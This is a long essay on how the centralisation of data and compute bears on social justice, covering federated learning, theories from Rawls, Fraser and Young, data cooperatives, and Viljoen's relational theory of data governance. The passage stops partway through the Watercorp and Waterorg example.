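# Decentralisation and social justice in the governance of data and algorithmic systems

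## What can be centralised, and what counts as just

Organisations that build algorithmic systems need data and compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run models. A few firms or states can hold these resources, or many people, communities and regions can share them. Philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and campaigners disagree about which arrangement is more just. Some would spread the ownership of data among citizens, while others want democratic public bodies to own it. Others would leave production with a few big producers and share out what they earn. Some Indigenous peoples and regional governments claim a right to govern data about themselves.

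Part of the disagreement arises because "centralisation" and "justice" each have several meanings. Storage, access, control and money can each be centralised, and a system may be highly centralised in one respect and hardly at all in another. Justice can concern how much each person gets, or whether people stand as equals with those who make the rules.

### Location, access, decisions and value

A system is centralised when few actors control one of four things: where its data and machines are located, access to the data, decisions about its use, or the value it produces. It is decentralised when many actors, who do not answer to a single authority, control that same thing. A system can be centralised in one of these ways and decentralised in another, so the word "decentralised" is vague unless the writer specifies which is meant.

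In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Digital Public Infrastructures*, Crowcroft and Nakib discuss shared public systems such as national digital identity, and separate the location of data from access to it. They write that where data sits is "orthogonal to who can read it, who can alter it". They illustrate this with encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Suppose a government stores everybody's records in one building, but each citizen alone holds the key to her own. Anyone who copies the records cannot read them, and the citizen's main remaining worry is that the government might cut off her access. Now suppose the records sit on a million home computers, but the government has kept copies of all the keys. It can read any records it can reach, so this design is more centralised in access than the single building, even though its storage is more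 dispersed.

Parts of a system can be decentralised while one organisation still controls it. Crowcroft and Nakib give Apple's iCloud as an example of decentralised keys, although Apple runs the service. Estonia keeps parts of its digital citizenship systems in several countries as a precaution against disaster or attack, but still controls them.

They treat efficiency as a further question, and argue that pooling data in one place takes more energy, adds delay, makes the system less resilient and gives attackers a better target. Their argument includes no measurements and concerns the storage of personal data, so it does not establish the most efficient way to train a large model. They also concede that spreading access has a drawback, because a government without keys cannot use identity data to plan, "whether for good or for bad". Techniques for computing on encrypted data might give a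 central agency its statistics without the individual records. They say the Covid contact-tracing system that Google and Apple designed could have done this, though nobody used it that way.

Access to data does not determine who decides how it is used or who profits from it. A hospital clerk can read a patient's record but have no say in how the hospital uses it. A patient can hold the only key to her file and unlock it for one research project, but have no claim on the income from the resulting product.

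An invented example makes the four senses easier to tell apart. Ten hospitals hold patient records that together would be enough to train a model to detect a serious disease early. Four kinds of organisation might train the model. The details in the table are assumptions, and each could be different.

| Who runs it | Where data and machines are | Who can read and use the data | Who decides | Who receives the value |
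|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | The company's data centre | Its engineers | Managers, who answer to shareholders | Shareholders, through licence fees; patients of hospitals that pay |
| A public agency | One government data centre | Its staff and the researchers they approve | Officials, who answer to elected ministers | The public health service and its patients |
| A patients' cooperative | Rented space in one commercial data centre | Researchers whom the members admit | Members, with one vote each | Members, through shared fees or cheaper care |
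| The hospitals, by federated learning | Records and training at each hospital; one server combines the results | Each hospital reads its own records; all can use the model | Whoever runs the server, unless the hospitals agree on joint control | Open until the hospitals sign a contract |

The cooperative, whose members pool their data and decide together who may use it, spreads decisions more widely than any of the others but puts every record in one place. The company and the agency are nearly alike in location and access, but they differ in whom the decision-makers answer to and where the money goes.

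### How federated learning works

Federated learning is the most commonly proposed technical route to decentralisation. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit known cases. Engineers ordinarily gather all the training data in one place, but in federated learning they send the model to the data. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A central server sends every participating hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records, which changes the numbers slightly, and returns the new numbers. The server combines them into a new shared model and sends it out again. This repeats until the model meets a preset stopping criterion.

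Google introduced federated learning in 2016 and uses it to predict the next word a person will type, according to *Federated learning* (2025), a primer on its possible use by regulators. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT* (2025) reports that departments at eight German university hospitals used the method to train a shared model on heart scans. In each of twenty rounds, every hospital made ten passes through its own data, and a server behind a firewall at Heidelberg University then averaged the results. No patient data left any hospital. The team also encrypted its traffic and restricted who could connect, but said these steps eased only some of the method's remaining privacy and security concerns.

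The German hospitals decentralised the location of the records and kept the averaging in one place. Federated learning does not determine whether those who hold the records or those who run the server make the decisions and receive the value. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* (2026) notes that participants still have to settle who owns the model, how they update it and audit it for bias, and how they compensate the sites. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (2026) adds who may start a training run and who may approve a model update. It also reports that when the server waits for every site, the slowest one holds up each round, and that one melanoma study needed several days per experiment, partly for this reason. In the invented example, the company could adopt federated learning and never see a record, yet still own the model and collect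 every fee.

### Rawls on shares and opportunities

Whether any of these arrangements is just depends on the standard used. Distributive justice concerns how people share benefits and burdens, and its most influential modern theorist is the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls reasoned that nobody deserves to be born rich or poor, gifted or not, so these facts alone give no one a claim to more. He therefore took equal shares as the starting point and held that any departure from them must be justifiable to everyone, above all to those who end up with least.

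Two principles follow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives in his later wording. The first assigns every person the same full set of basic liberties, such as free speech, freedom of conscience and the vote. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls named the last condition the difference principle. These requirements are ranked in that order, so a society may not give up equal liberties for economic gain, or fair opportunity for higher incomes for the least advantaged.

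Fair equality of opportunity asks for more than the absence of discrimination. If talent and ambition are spread evenly across social classes, then about a quarter of the people in any occupation should come from the poorest quarter of families. The difference principle is easiest to see with numbers. The encyclopedia compares four economies by the average income of their worst-off, middle and best-off groups:

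| Group | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C | Economy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Best-off | 10,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |

Under the difference principle, C is the just choice because its worst-off group does better than the worst-off group in any other option. Under this principle, it doesn't matter that D produces more than twice as much in total as C if the groups are equal in size, that the middle and top groups would prefer D, or that B is more equal than C.

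The difference principle does not favour centralisation or decentralisation in advance. If a company that kept all the licence income could provide early diagnosis so cheaply that the poorest patients fared better than under a cooperative, the principle would favour the company. But Rawls meant his principles for the main institutions of a society taken together, its constitution, economy and legal system, and not for a single contract between a firm and ten hospitals. He also required that the political liberties, alone among the basic liberties, have "fair value", meaning that equally able and motivated citizens should have similar chances to hold office and influence elections, however rich they are. A concentration of proceeds that let its owners buy political influence would therefore be unjust even if it raised the incomes of the poorest. Rawls favoured a wide spread of productive property,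 and advocates of a data-owning democracy have since extended this conclusion to data.

### Fraser and Young on standing and power

Rawls also assumed, for simplicity, a closed society that people enter only by birth and leave only by death. This assumption fits data poorly, because a firm can collect records in one country, pay people in a second to label them and sell the model in a third. In *Re-framing Justice in a Globalizing World* (2005), the critical theorist Nancy Fraser objected to the habit of treating the citizens of one state as the only people owed justice. She defines justice as parity of participation, meaning social arrangements under which everyone can take part in social life as a peer. Three kinds of obstacle can prevent this: people may lack the resources to take part (maldistribution), institutions may treat some as worth less than others (misrecognition), or the rules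 and boundaries of politics may deny people a voice (misrepresentation).

Fraser insists that maldistribution, misrecognition and misrepresentation are not merely by-products of one another, and the hospital example supports this. Patients who cannot afford the test suffer maldistribution. If the record system has no way to enter a transgender patient correctly, that patient suffers misrecognition, which a free test would not fix. Patients with no say over the use of their records suffer misrepresentation, even if the hospital treats them generously and with respect. Fraser adds a deeper kind of misrepresentation, misframing, in which the boundary of a political community excludes people from making claims within it. If the company had trained its model on records from a poorer country, patients there might have no court, regulator or ballot in the company's home state through which to press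 a claim.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young went further in shifting attention from who has what to how people relate to one another. Theorists of relational equality hold that justice is also about people standing as equals, free of domination. Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, which draws on her work of around 1990, names two forms of injustice, oppression and domination. Oppression holds a group of people back from developing their abilities and expressing their needs. It takes five forms: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Young had in mind oppression that arises without a tyrant, through the ordinary workings of well-meaning societies in which people follow rules, do their jobs and never see themselves as oppressors. This makes the concept useful for algorithmic systems, where often no single person is responsible for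 a harm.

In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) applies the five forms of oppression to data-driven systems. Naudts's example of exploitation is the labour of workers in low-income countries who label violent and sexual material, with little psychological support, so that others can enjoy cleaner language models. The example of marginalisation is Street Bump, an app that used the motion sensors in residents' smartphones to find potholes in Boston. Poor people were less likely to own smartphones, and ownership among older residents could be as low as 16 per cent, so the city collected less data where need was often greatest. People experience powerlessness when they have no authority over how others collect, classify and use data about them. Airport scanners designed around a fixed idea of the human body flag transgender travellers as security threats. Naudts classes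 imposing that norm as cultural imperialism, and the invasive searches that these travellers learn to expect as violence.

Naudts would reserve the term oppression for social groups with a structural disadvantage, though groups that exist only in an algorithm's categories, such as people who share a pattern of clicks, can also suffer unjust restrictions. Collecting more data is not always the remedy when people are missing from a database. Sex workers, drug users and political dissidents may have good reason to stay out, and a just system would still have to serve their interests.

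Young defines domination as exclusion from a share in determining one's own actions or their conditions. Naudts stresses that it exists wherever someone can interfere arbitrarily in another's choices, even if they never do. An online service that can rewrite its algorithm at will has this power over its users even when it changes nothing. The relational view therefore differs from a concern for shares alone. If the company in the hospital example charged a low price and treated patients well, but could triple the price next month, patients would have little to complain of judged by their present shares. On the relational view they would already have a complaint, because their good treatment would depend on the company's goodwill. Reasonable people differ on how much that complaint should weigh against a real gain in early diagnoses, and much of the argument for and against decentralised decisions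 depends on this question.

### From biased outputs to power

The movement for algorithmic justice began with errors in facial analysis software. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that face-detection software failed to register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In 2016 she launched the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning organisation. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) then tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. These figures describe products of that time, but they gave campaigners hard-to-dismiss evidence of inequality in products already on sale.

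One response to a finding of this kind is to train on more varied faces until the error rates match. This is worth doing, but it leaves many problems unsolved, and a face recogniser that works equally well on everyone is also a better tool for watching everyone. The Algorithmic Justice League itself now asks for more than accuracy. It wants consent free of coercion and a ban on some uses, including surveillance and the selection of targets for lethal force.

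The hospital example shows, with invented figures, how a system can pass a statistical test of fairness and still distribute its benefits unjustly. Doctors working alone miss 30 per cent of cases of the disease and the model misses 5 per cent, for rich and poor patients alike. Poorer patients' records helped to train the model, but the company sets a price that mainly hospitals in richer districts can pay. Of 1,000 sick patients from richer districts, all attend a hospital with the model, while only 100 of 1,000 from poorer districts do. An auditor who checks the model's errors finds that it missed 5 per cent of cases in each group, 50 of 1,000 richer patients and 5 of 100 poorer ones, and passes it as fair. Across all the sick, however, 50 richer patients and 275 poorer ones go undiagnosed, because most of the poorer patients see doctors working without the model.

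Naudts describes the general problem that a fairness metric may secure an equal distribution of one resource at one moment, among people privileged enough to have reached the point of decision. Counting all the sick, rather than only the population the auditor chose, exposes the gap at once, 5 per cent against 27.5. This is a good reason to measure shares more widely, but it does not address who makes the decisions. If the company gave the model to every hospital free of charge, the error rates would match across the whole population, and the company could still withdraw it whenever it liked. Braun and Hummel (2022), in *Data justice and data solidarity*, make a similar distinction. They accept that fairness is an important part of justice and do not claim that it cannot be formalised. They argue that a distribution or procedure can look fair and still fail to recognise the people it affects,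 or oppress them.

Data justice, a body of work that judges the collection and use of data by standards of social justice, grew from this wider complaint. The immediate trigger was Edward Snowden's leak of American surveillance files in 2013. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022) recount in *Data justice* that public debate afterwards mostly set security and efficiency against privacy, which suggested that mass data collection affected everyone alike. Scholars of data justice replied that its burdens fall mostly on poor and marginalised people, whom institutions sort and score more often and with more serious consequences.

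In *What is data justice*, Linnet Taylor (2017) gave the idea an early systematic form. She defined data justice as fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated because of the data they produce, so fairness in her usage covers much more than error rates. She proposed three pillars. Visibility covers both the right to privacy and the right to appear in data where absence would mean neglect. Engagement with technology includes the freedom to refuse it. Non-discrimination requires the power to detect and prevent unfair treatment.

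*Exploring Data Justice* (Dencik, Hintz, Redden and colleagues, 2019) introduced papers from a 2018 conference in Cardiff held by the Data Justice Lab, a research group there. It reported a division that has lasted. Some see "just data" as an ideal that can guide reforms. Others see the phrase as close to a contradiction while a few companies and states hold so much power, and consider data justice useful mainly as a form of criticism.

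Lina Dencik has since sided more firmly with the critics. In *'Rescuing' data justice?*, Dencik (2025) argues that European responses have turned justice into individual rights and market correction. The European Union's data protection law gives each person claims over her own data, and corporate ethics codes and the EU's AI Act mostly aim to find faults in particular systems. Dencik draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who holds that the important effects of data occur across populations. In the hospital example, a patient who withdraws her records will still be assessed by a model trained on other people's records. Individual control therefore spreads access to data without changing who makes decisions about the model. Dencik proposes collective institutions that can direct its use.

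Dencik's case rests on a reading of European policy rather than a comparison of outcomes. However, Dencik cites research on workplaces in Germany and Sweden, where works councils or laws on shared decision-making left employees better placed to deal with data-driven management. Some of Dencik's own examples also count in favour of rights. In the Netherlands, campaigners went to court against SyRI, a data-driven system in the welfare sector, arguing that it infringed human rights, and won.

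## The case for spreading ownership of data

Dencik wants collective institutions that can direct the use of data. Another group of writers makes a similar demand, based on Rawls's view that a just society must prevent a small class from owning most of its productive assets, which they take to include data. In their view, a country where a few companies control the records firms use to build services and train models has the same fault as one where a few families own the land and factories, and it needs the same kind of remedy.

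### Property-owning democracy

Rawls called his preferred economic order a property-owning democracy. Muldoon (2022), in *Data-owning democracy or digital socialism?*, traces the phrase to British Conservatives of the 1920s and credits the economist James Meade with bringing it into political philosophy. In Rawls's version, people own productive assets privately, but the law keeps ownership spread out, notably by taxing large inheritances. This is predistribution, which spreads productive assets before people earn income rather than redistributing income afterwards.

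Rawls did not think a generous welfare state would satisfy his theory, though many readers long assumed it would, as Loi, Dehaye and Hafen (2020) explain in *Towards Rawlsian 'property-owning democracy' through personal data platform cooperatives*. He granted that the worst-off live better in a welfare state than under unregulated capitalism, but objected that a welfare state can provide good schools, health care and insurance and still allow a small class "to have a near monopoly of the means of production".

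Rawls had two objections to this. The first was that it denies people fair access to positions of authority. Children who inherit productive property start far ahead in the competition for such positions, and schooling cannot close the gap, partly because well-placed parents also pass on contacts and cultural advantages. The second was that redistribution stalls when it conflicts with the interests of powerful economic elites. A welfare state depends on taxing the people best able to block the tax, so it may never raise the worst-off as far as the difference principle requires.

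People who do not accept Rawls's principles can still favour predistribution. Loi and colleagues cite the political scientist Jacob Hacker, who argues that relying heavily on taxes and transfers provokes a backlash because it makes taxes conspicuous and feeds the complaint that government interferes with earnings the market has distributed fairly.

### From capital to data

Loi and colleagues apply Rawls's reasoning to personal data, starting from the authority that large holdings of it confer. A platform's managers decide what it records and which uses of the data to offer, while users can only accept or refuse. Other writers worry mainly about the income from data, but Loi and colleagues are more concerned with this power to set terms, and they count holding it among the positions that Rawls wanted open to all.

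They attribute this concentration of power to the network effects of many online services, where each additional user makes the service more valuable to the others. People want to join the social network their friends use, so a rival with a better product but few users struggles to attract them. Google benefits from several such effects. More users attract more advertisers, and Google learns from users' clicks which results answered a query, which improves the search engine and brings in still more users. Such markets tend towards a single dominant company, which also ends up with most of the data.

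Loi and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the present market is as efficient as possible, so that people gain at least as much from free services as they would if companies paid for data and users paid for services. They argue that this market would still violate fair equality of opportunity, because very few people ever have the chance to control a large body of data, and the class people are born into strongly affects who gets that chance.

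A critic could reply that fair equality of opportunity governs who gets positions of authority, not how many there are. A country could have only ten such posts and still fill them without regard to class. Loi and colleagues answer, as Rawls did about capital, that the further the top positions are above the rest, the harder it is to stop children from privileged families from winning them. Dividing the same authority into smaller portions leaves less for them to win. This empirical prediction is plausible, but Loi and colleagues support it by analogy with Rawls's argument, without data on who comes to run technology companies.

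Data is also non-rival, unlike land. A company can hand over a copy of its records and keep the original, whereas land reform gives one person a field by taking it from another. Governments could therefore spread control of data without confiscating anything. European Union law already gives people a right to data portability, which lets them obtain a machine-readable copy of personal data that a company holds about them. One person's copy has little use or bargaining value by itself, however, so people have to pool their copies, and Loi and colleagues propose data cooperatives for this purpose.

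### How a data cooperative would work

In this cooperative design, every participant has two roles. As an account holder, she collects copies of her data on a platform and decides who may use each part and for what purpose, much as a bank customer decides who gets her money. She can change these decisions later. As a member of the cooperative, she has one vote, like everyone else, on the rules that apply to all accounts. Members decide questions such as whether the platform should hold genetic data, whether insurers may apply to use it, and how to spend the surplus left after running costs.

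Members of a cooperative also vote on the design of the platform. Loi and colleagues give this unusual weight because people cannot read every privacy notice and often accept the default settings. Whoever chooses the defaults therefore influences what millions of people share. Hired experts would prepare alternative designs, full-time executives would carry out the members' choice, and the general assembly would have the final say on ethically important matters.

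The ten hospitals of the earlier example show how this might go, again with invented details.

1. Forty thousand patients join a cooperative. Each asks her hospital for a copy of her record and deposits it in her account, and the hospital keeps the original.
2. The assembly agrees to admit companies that want to train a disease-detection model. It bars insurers and requires any company it admits to supply the finished model to all ten hospitals at a price each can afford.
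3. A company applies. The cooperative asks every patient for consent, and 25,000 agree, some of them for their scans but not their genetic data.
4. The company trains its model and pays a fee. After deducting costs, the members vote to spend the rest on follow-up care in the poorest districts.

The condition in step 2 would matter most. If every hospital had the model, missed cases in the poorer districts would fall from 275 to 50 in every 1,000, the same rate as in the richer districts.

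The company might refuse the condition, though. Copying the records leaves the originals with the hospitals, and if the law lets hospitals license them without consulting anyone, the company can go to them instead of the cooperative. Loi and colleagues accept that other copies will remain in use. Their best answer is that the cooperative can offer something the hospitals cannot, because only the patient can authorise linking her hospital record with data on her genome, fitness and shopping. Linked records can reveal more than the same records kept apart. How much this helps the patients negotiate depends on whether the company needs the links, and a company that only wants to read scans may not.

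### Civic platforms, personal property and wages

Cooperatives are one of several ways to spread control over data. The political theorist Roberta Fischli coined the term data-owning democracy for a system in which citizens at large hold data as a form of capital. *Data-owning democracy* (Fischli, 2024) combines two tiers of ownership. In one tier, citizens generate data together on public platforms and decide how to use it. Muldoon's examples include residents who choose where to place sensors that measure noise, air quality and energy use in their neighbourhood, as in DECODE, a pilot project in Barcelona and Amsterdam. In the other tier, people automatically receive a machine-readable copy of the data they generate with commercial services. They may give it to researchers, sell it or pool it in a cooperative.

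European law gives people copies of their personal data only if they ask, whereas Fischli's proposal would provide them automatically. Her civic tier would also cover data that individual copies would miss, such as a street's noise levels, which are not any one resident's personal data. Loi and colleagues appeal to equal opportunity, while Fischli draws on republican theory, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. On that view, a city's reliance on a private company for traffic data is a problem even if the company treats the city well. Public bodies have built parts of the civic tier. *Empowering Digital Democracy*, by Fischli and Muldoon, draws on DECODE and D-CENT, two EU-funded projects that produced platforms for citizen participation.

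The philosopher Francis Cheneval proposes giving each person property rights in her own data. In *Property rights of personal data and the financing of pensions*, Cheneval (2021) argues that companies that collect data keep the benefits and leave others to bear the costs. Under his proposal, the person described by the data would always be one of its owners, and those who process it could become co-owners. People could then trade on a data market, which might help to pay for pensions.

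Cheneval's case rests partly on John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people own themselves and come to own unowned things by working on them. Mainz (2020), in *But anyone can mix their labor*, objects that these two grounds for ownership conflict when applied to data. Mainz imagines an actor who tells a friend over dinner that he has terminal cancer. The friend, secretly a journalist, transcribes the conversation. If recording data makes a person its owner, the journalist owns at least part of the transcript and may sell it. Cheneval could avoid this by saying that people own data about themselves because they own themselves. But then nobody else could gain a share by processing it, just as a surgeon does not come to own part of a patient, and Cheneval could no longer explain co-ownership. In the hospital example, a hospital that took and stored a scan would own no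 part of it.

Mainz does not address Cheneval's separate Rawlsian argument. But any scheme of individual sale faces another problem, whatever its philosophical grounds. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that data about one person is often data about others. For example, a person who uploads her genome to a genealogy site exposes facts about relatives who never agreed. If every patient may sell separately, a few sellers can reveal much about those who refuse. This favours collective decisions, although a cooperative also leaves out relatives who are not members. Cofone, in *Beyond Data Ownership*, doubts that property rules alone can give people control, and would combine consent requirements with a right to sue for harm to privacy.

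Economists and computer scientists have proposed a fourth model, in which data counts at least partly as labour. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) object in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* that companies treat data as capital they have created by watching willing people, and so neglect users' part in making it. Two of them, Lanier and Weyl, explain in a summary, also titled *Should we treat data as labor?*, that a few companies buy nearly all the data. A dominant buyer keeps the price low and buys less than would be best for society, just as a monopolist seller keeps the price high and sells less. Users who expect no payment also have little reason to supply better data. Lanier and Weyl consider three remedies: stronger competition, "data labour unions" that can bargain and call strikes, and perhaps a minimum wage for data.

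The table applies all four proposals to the company that wants patients' records for its model.

| Proposal | What a patient holds | Who sets the terms | Where the company's payment goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (Loi and colleagues) | An account with copies of her records, and one vote | The members' assembly, then each patient for her own records | Into a surplus that the members allocate |
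| Two tiers (Fischli) | Automatic copies of her records, and a say over civic data | Each patient, or a cooperative she chooses to join | To the patient or her cooperative |
| Individual property (Cheneval) | Co-ownership of her records | The co-owners, by contract | To the co-owners; the patient's part could support her pension |
| Data as labour (Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues) | A claim to payment for what she supplies | A union that bargains with the company | To patients, as something like wages |

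The labour model suits hospital records least well. Lanier and Weyl have in mind people who tag photographs and review barbershops, and a patient does nothing comparable to produce a scan. The model does make strikes central, however, and a cooperative would also need collective refusal to enforce its conditions. The proposals for property and wages depend far more on how much money they could bring each person than the proposal for cooperatives does.

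### Is control over data a basic good?

Fair equality of opportunity cannot require that everyone have the same chance of holding every kind of power, and Loi and colleagues accept that societies must set priorities. They give priority to goods that people need to develop their talents and motivation at all, such as education and health care. They "speculate" that control over data is now such a good, and cite as evidence Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the centre of a scandal over the use of Facebook data in political campaigns.

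This is the weakest step in the argument. A child without schooling is at a disadvantage in almost every occupation, whereas an adult who has never had a say over a large dataset can still become a nurse, a judge or a minister. Data helps those who compete by using it, such as advertisers, political campaigns and founders of technology firms, and the advantage usually belongs to an organisation. A vote in a patients' cooperative would not help a member win a job or an election. The Cambridge Analytica case shows that campaigns wanted personal data, but not that the data won them votes.

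Loi and colleagues reply that the list of basic goods changes over time. Literacy is a fair comparison, since it matters far more in an economy that depends on written work. As employers, lenders and governments rely more on models trained on personal data, the power to influence those models may become more like literacy, but Loi and colleagues have not shown that it already has.

Loi and colleagues also have a better argument, which appears mostly in their notes. Rawls requires that the political liberties have fair value for rich and poor alike. If control over data gives its holders outsized political influence, it breaches this requirement, even if it never damages anyone's career and data does not resemble schooling. The argument supports any measure that would reduce this influence, including competition law or limits on the use of data in campaigns, so it gives less support to cooperatives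 in particular. Loi and colleagues claim only that the cooperative is one option worth considering. Muldoon thinks public ownership would do more, because data-owning democracy leaves workplaces and long-term investment outside democratic control.

### What one vote is worth

Loi and colleagues say that a cooperative would give its members "intermediate" control, more than an ordinary user has and less than the head of a large company, and could create a "middle class" of data control. This claim is hard to reconcile with the size a cooperative might need. Migros, a Swiss retail cooperative, had more than 2.3 million members at the end of 2025. In a data cooperative that large, each member would have one of more than 2.3 million votes.

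By one crude measure, a person who joins a group that governs its members' data by vote has no more control than she would over a single record of her own. Suppose each member contributes one record, and a member's control is her share of the votes multiplied by the number of records the group governs. In a group of 1,000, she has a thousandth of the say over 1,000 records, which comes to one record. The result is the same with a million members.

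Defenders can answer that the measure assumes a pool is worth only the sum of its parts. A thousand records may be too few to train a useful model while a million may be enough, so a one-millionth say over a useful model can be worth more than full control of a record that nobody wants. They can add that a member may persuade other members, which a user facing a company's terms cannot do. Members of a cooperative would also at least choose between alternative rules, including the default settings that strongly influence what people share.

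The other protection is the right to leave. Loi and colleagues would let any member take a copy of her data, demand the deletion of the original and join a rival cooperative, so that no majority could keep her in against her will. This works only if there are several cooperatives to choose from, and leaving does not remove the effect of her record on a model already trained on it. It also doesn't address Viljoen's point that a model trained on other people's data will still be used to assess her.

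The limited evidence on whether members' votes have real influence is mixed. Werling (2026), in *Data Cooperatives As Data Trusts*, compares two cases and finds that democratic control by members can perform the main governance tasks of a data trust, a body that manages data on behalf of others. Werling considers this arrangement especially suited to sectors with many small and medium-sized firms, which probably have more at stake in each decision, and more time to study it, than patients would. Tortorici (2026), in *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, studies the Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing service in New York that its drivers own. Using 16 interviews and six months of observation, Tortorici shows how the cooperative's effort to grow led to a split between its members and the platform's infrastructure. The members own a ride-hailing business rather than a pool of data, but their case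 shows that people can lose control of the technology even if they keep their votes. Small groups can also capture cooperatives from within, a danger that Loi and colleagues do not examine at length.

### Cooperatives in 2025 and 2026

MIDATA in Zurich is the cooperative closest to the design. The 2020 article by Loi, Dehaye and the biologist Ernst Hafen discloses that Hafen was then MIDATA's president. Account holders can give researchers selective access to their data, and according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MIDATA* they have done so for a study of multiple sclerosis. A company listing, *MIDATA Genossenschaft* on Onlineinfo.ch, recorded the cooperative as active in June 2026, with the non-profit purpose of running a secure platform for personal data, especially on health and education.

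MIDATA distinguishes account holders from members. One of its formal purposes is to promote wide membership among account holders, which suggests that people can use the platform without becoming voting members. Members elect the board and the auditors and decide on the articles of association. MIDATA's *Become a member* invites any resident of Switzerland to join but gives no membership figure.

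Most of the newer examples bear little resemblance to a cooperative of ordinary internet users. Nicole and colleagues, who advocate data cooperatives, describe the Credit Union Data Exchange, which American credit unions and their partners formed in 2023. Credit unions are banks that belong to their customers. Each one uploads its data, the exchange strips out identifying details, and approved outside firms can pay for access to the combined set. The income covers costs, and the rest goes to the participating credit unions. American credit unions have more than 142 million members between them, but the exchange's own members are institutions, and its board consists entirely of credit union leaders. Customers have a say only through their own credit unions. Nicole and colleagues also mention an emerging Ag Data Cooperative, through which farmers pool data and compare their performance. They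 do not say how many credit unions take part in the exchange or how many farmers take part in the cooperative.

It is therefore unclear how many people belong to data cooperatives or what share of any population they represent. This matters to Loi and colleagues because they expect fairer opportunity only if cooperatives control a significant part of the data economy.

It is also uncertain whether data cooperatives can survive. In 2022 Open Future judged European cooperatives such as polypoly and Salus.coop promising but thought the model had not yet been shown to be feasible. Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong (2025) studied six cooperatives in *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?* and report that many struggle to sustain themselves. They identify four influences on whether a cooperative lasts: funding, the surrounding environment, what members get for taking part, and dependence on large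 companies' technology. Cooperatives may therefore have to rely on the big platforms whose power they are meant to reduce.

Advocates point to the success of older cooperatives. More than 42 million Americans get their electricity from utilities owned by their customers, and over 60 per cent of the country's nearly 1,700 agricultural cooperatives have been in business for more than 50 years, according to Nicole and colleagues. They credit public policy for much of this success, including federal loans for rural electricity and favourable tax and competition rules for farmers. Similar support might help data cooperatives, but their members gain something different. Farming families who joined electric cooperatives in the 1930s got power lines that no company would build for them, whereas people who join a data cooperative today already have search engines and social networks, and mainly gain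 a vote in the cooperative.

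## The case for public and democratic ownership

A data cooperative gives its members a vote, but its data can also affect people who never joined. Some critics on the left see this problem in every plan to divide data among individuals or small groups. Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar Dencik draws on, argues that data about one person is valuable mainly for what it reveals about others, so everyone it affects should have a say in its use. Muldoon, a political scientist, argues that technology companies get most of their power from assets other than personal data, so citizens should own those assets too.

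### Data about one person, used on another

In 2018, privacy activists reported that the FBI had given nineteen companies and universities access to images of thousands of prisoners' tattoos so that they could develop tattoo-recognition software. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, starts from this project and imagines a company, TattooView AI, that sells police a tool for identifying gang members. The company has a picture of Adam's tattoo, and the police use the tool to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

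If prison staff photographed Adam against his will, a legal right to refuse would probably protect both men, because Adam would use it and the police would not have the image. But suppose Adam regrets his time in a gang. He uploads the picture to a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. TattooView buys the website. Adam has consented, and the company uses his picture as he hoped. The police still detain Ben, who had no part in any of this.

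Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. Data law deals almost entirely with vertical relations, through consent, contracts and rights of access. Horizontal relations connect everyone whose tattoos the company has collected with everyone the police judge by them. It makes no difference to Ben whether the picture came from Adam, a stranger or Ben himself, so giving each person control over his own picture would not protect Ben.

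Viljoen thinks it is misleading to treat the harm to Ben as a side effect, like pollution, as economists might. A factory owner would gladly eliminate the smoke if that were free, but TattooView earns its money by making predictions about people like Ben. Viljoen does agree that the deal between Adam and the company leaves out the harm to Ben. Because the company wants the patterns in the whole collection, one person's record has little bargaining value.

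Payment does not solve the problem either. Even if TattooView paid Adam, Ben would still be in custody. A market in data can also weaken existing protections. American immigration officers bought phone-location records from a broker, Venntel, to find and arrest people they suspected of being in the country illegally. Viljoen notes that the officers might have needed a warrant to demand such records from phone companies, but buying them like any other customer put the officers on firmer legal ground.

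The patients' cooperative has the same weakness. Its members voted to bar insurers, but they could vote to admit them for a large fee. An insurer might then learn to predict illness from scans and raise premiums for anyone whose scan looked risky, including people who had never heard of the cooperative. Viljoen makes this criticism of private data trusts, which generally pool the rights of the people who supply data and overlook the people it is used on.

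This is a strong argument for public rules on data use, but a weaker one for public ownership. A law forbidding police to detain anyone because of a tattoo match would protect Ben whoever owned the pictures. Viljoen's own conclusion concerns who makes decisions about data, and it would allow several kinds of ownership.

### Watercorp and Waterorg

A ban works when people already know which use of data is harmful. In other cases the same data can do good or harm, depending on who uses it and why. Viljoen imagines a company, Watercorp, that records every time a household fills a kettle, waters its herbs or brushes its teeth. Watercorp could use these records to help people save water. It could also raise prices at peak times, steer people towards a client's bottled drinks, or sell its findings to insurers and employers.

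Waterorg, the public water authority of a drought-prone area, collects the same data. It wants to reduce consumption and share water fairly as droughts get worse. The risk of shortages is highest in the driest and poorest districts, where more residents belong to minorities. A few citizens object that Waterorg is spying on them and will use the results to restrict their water.

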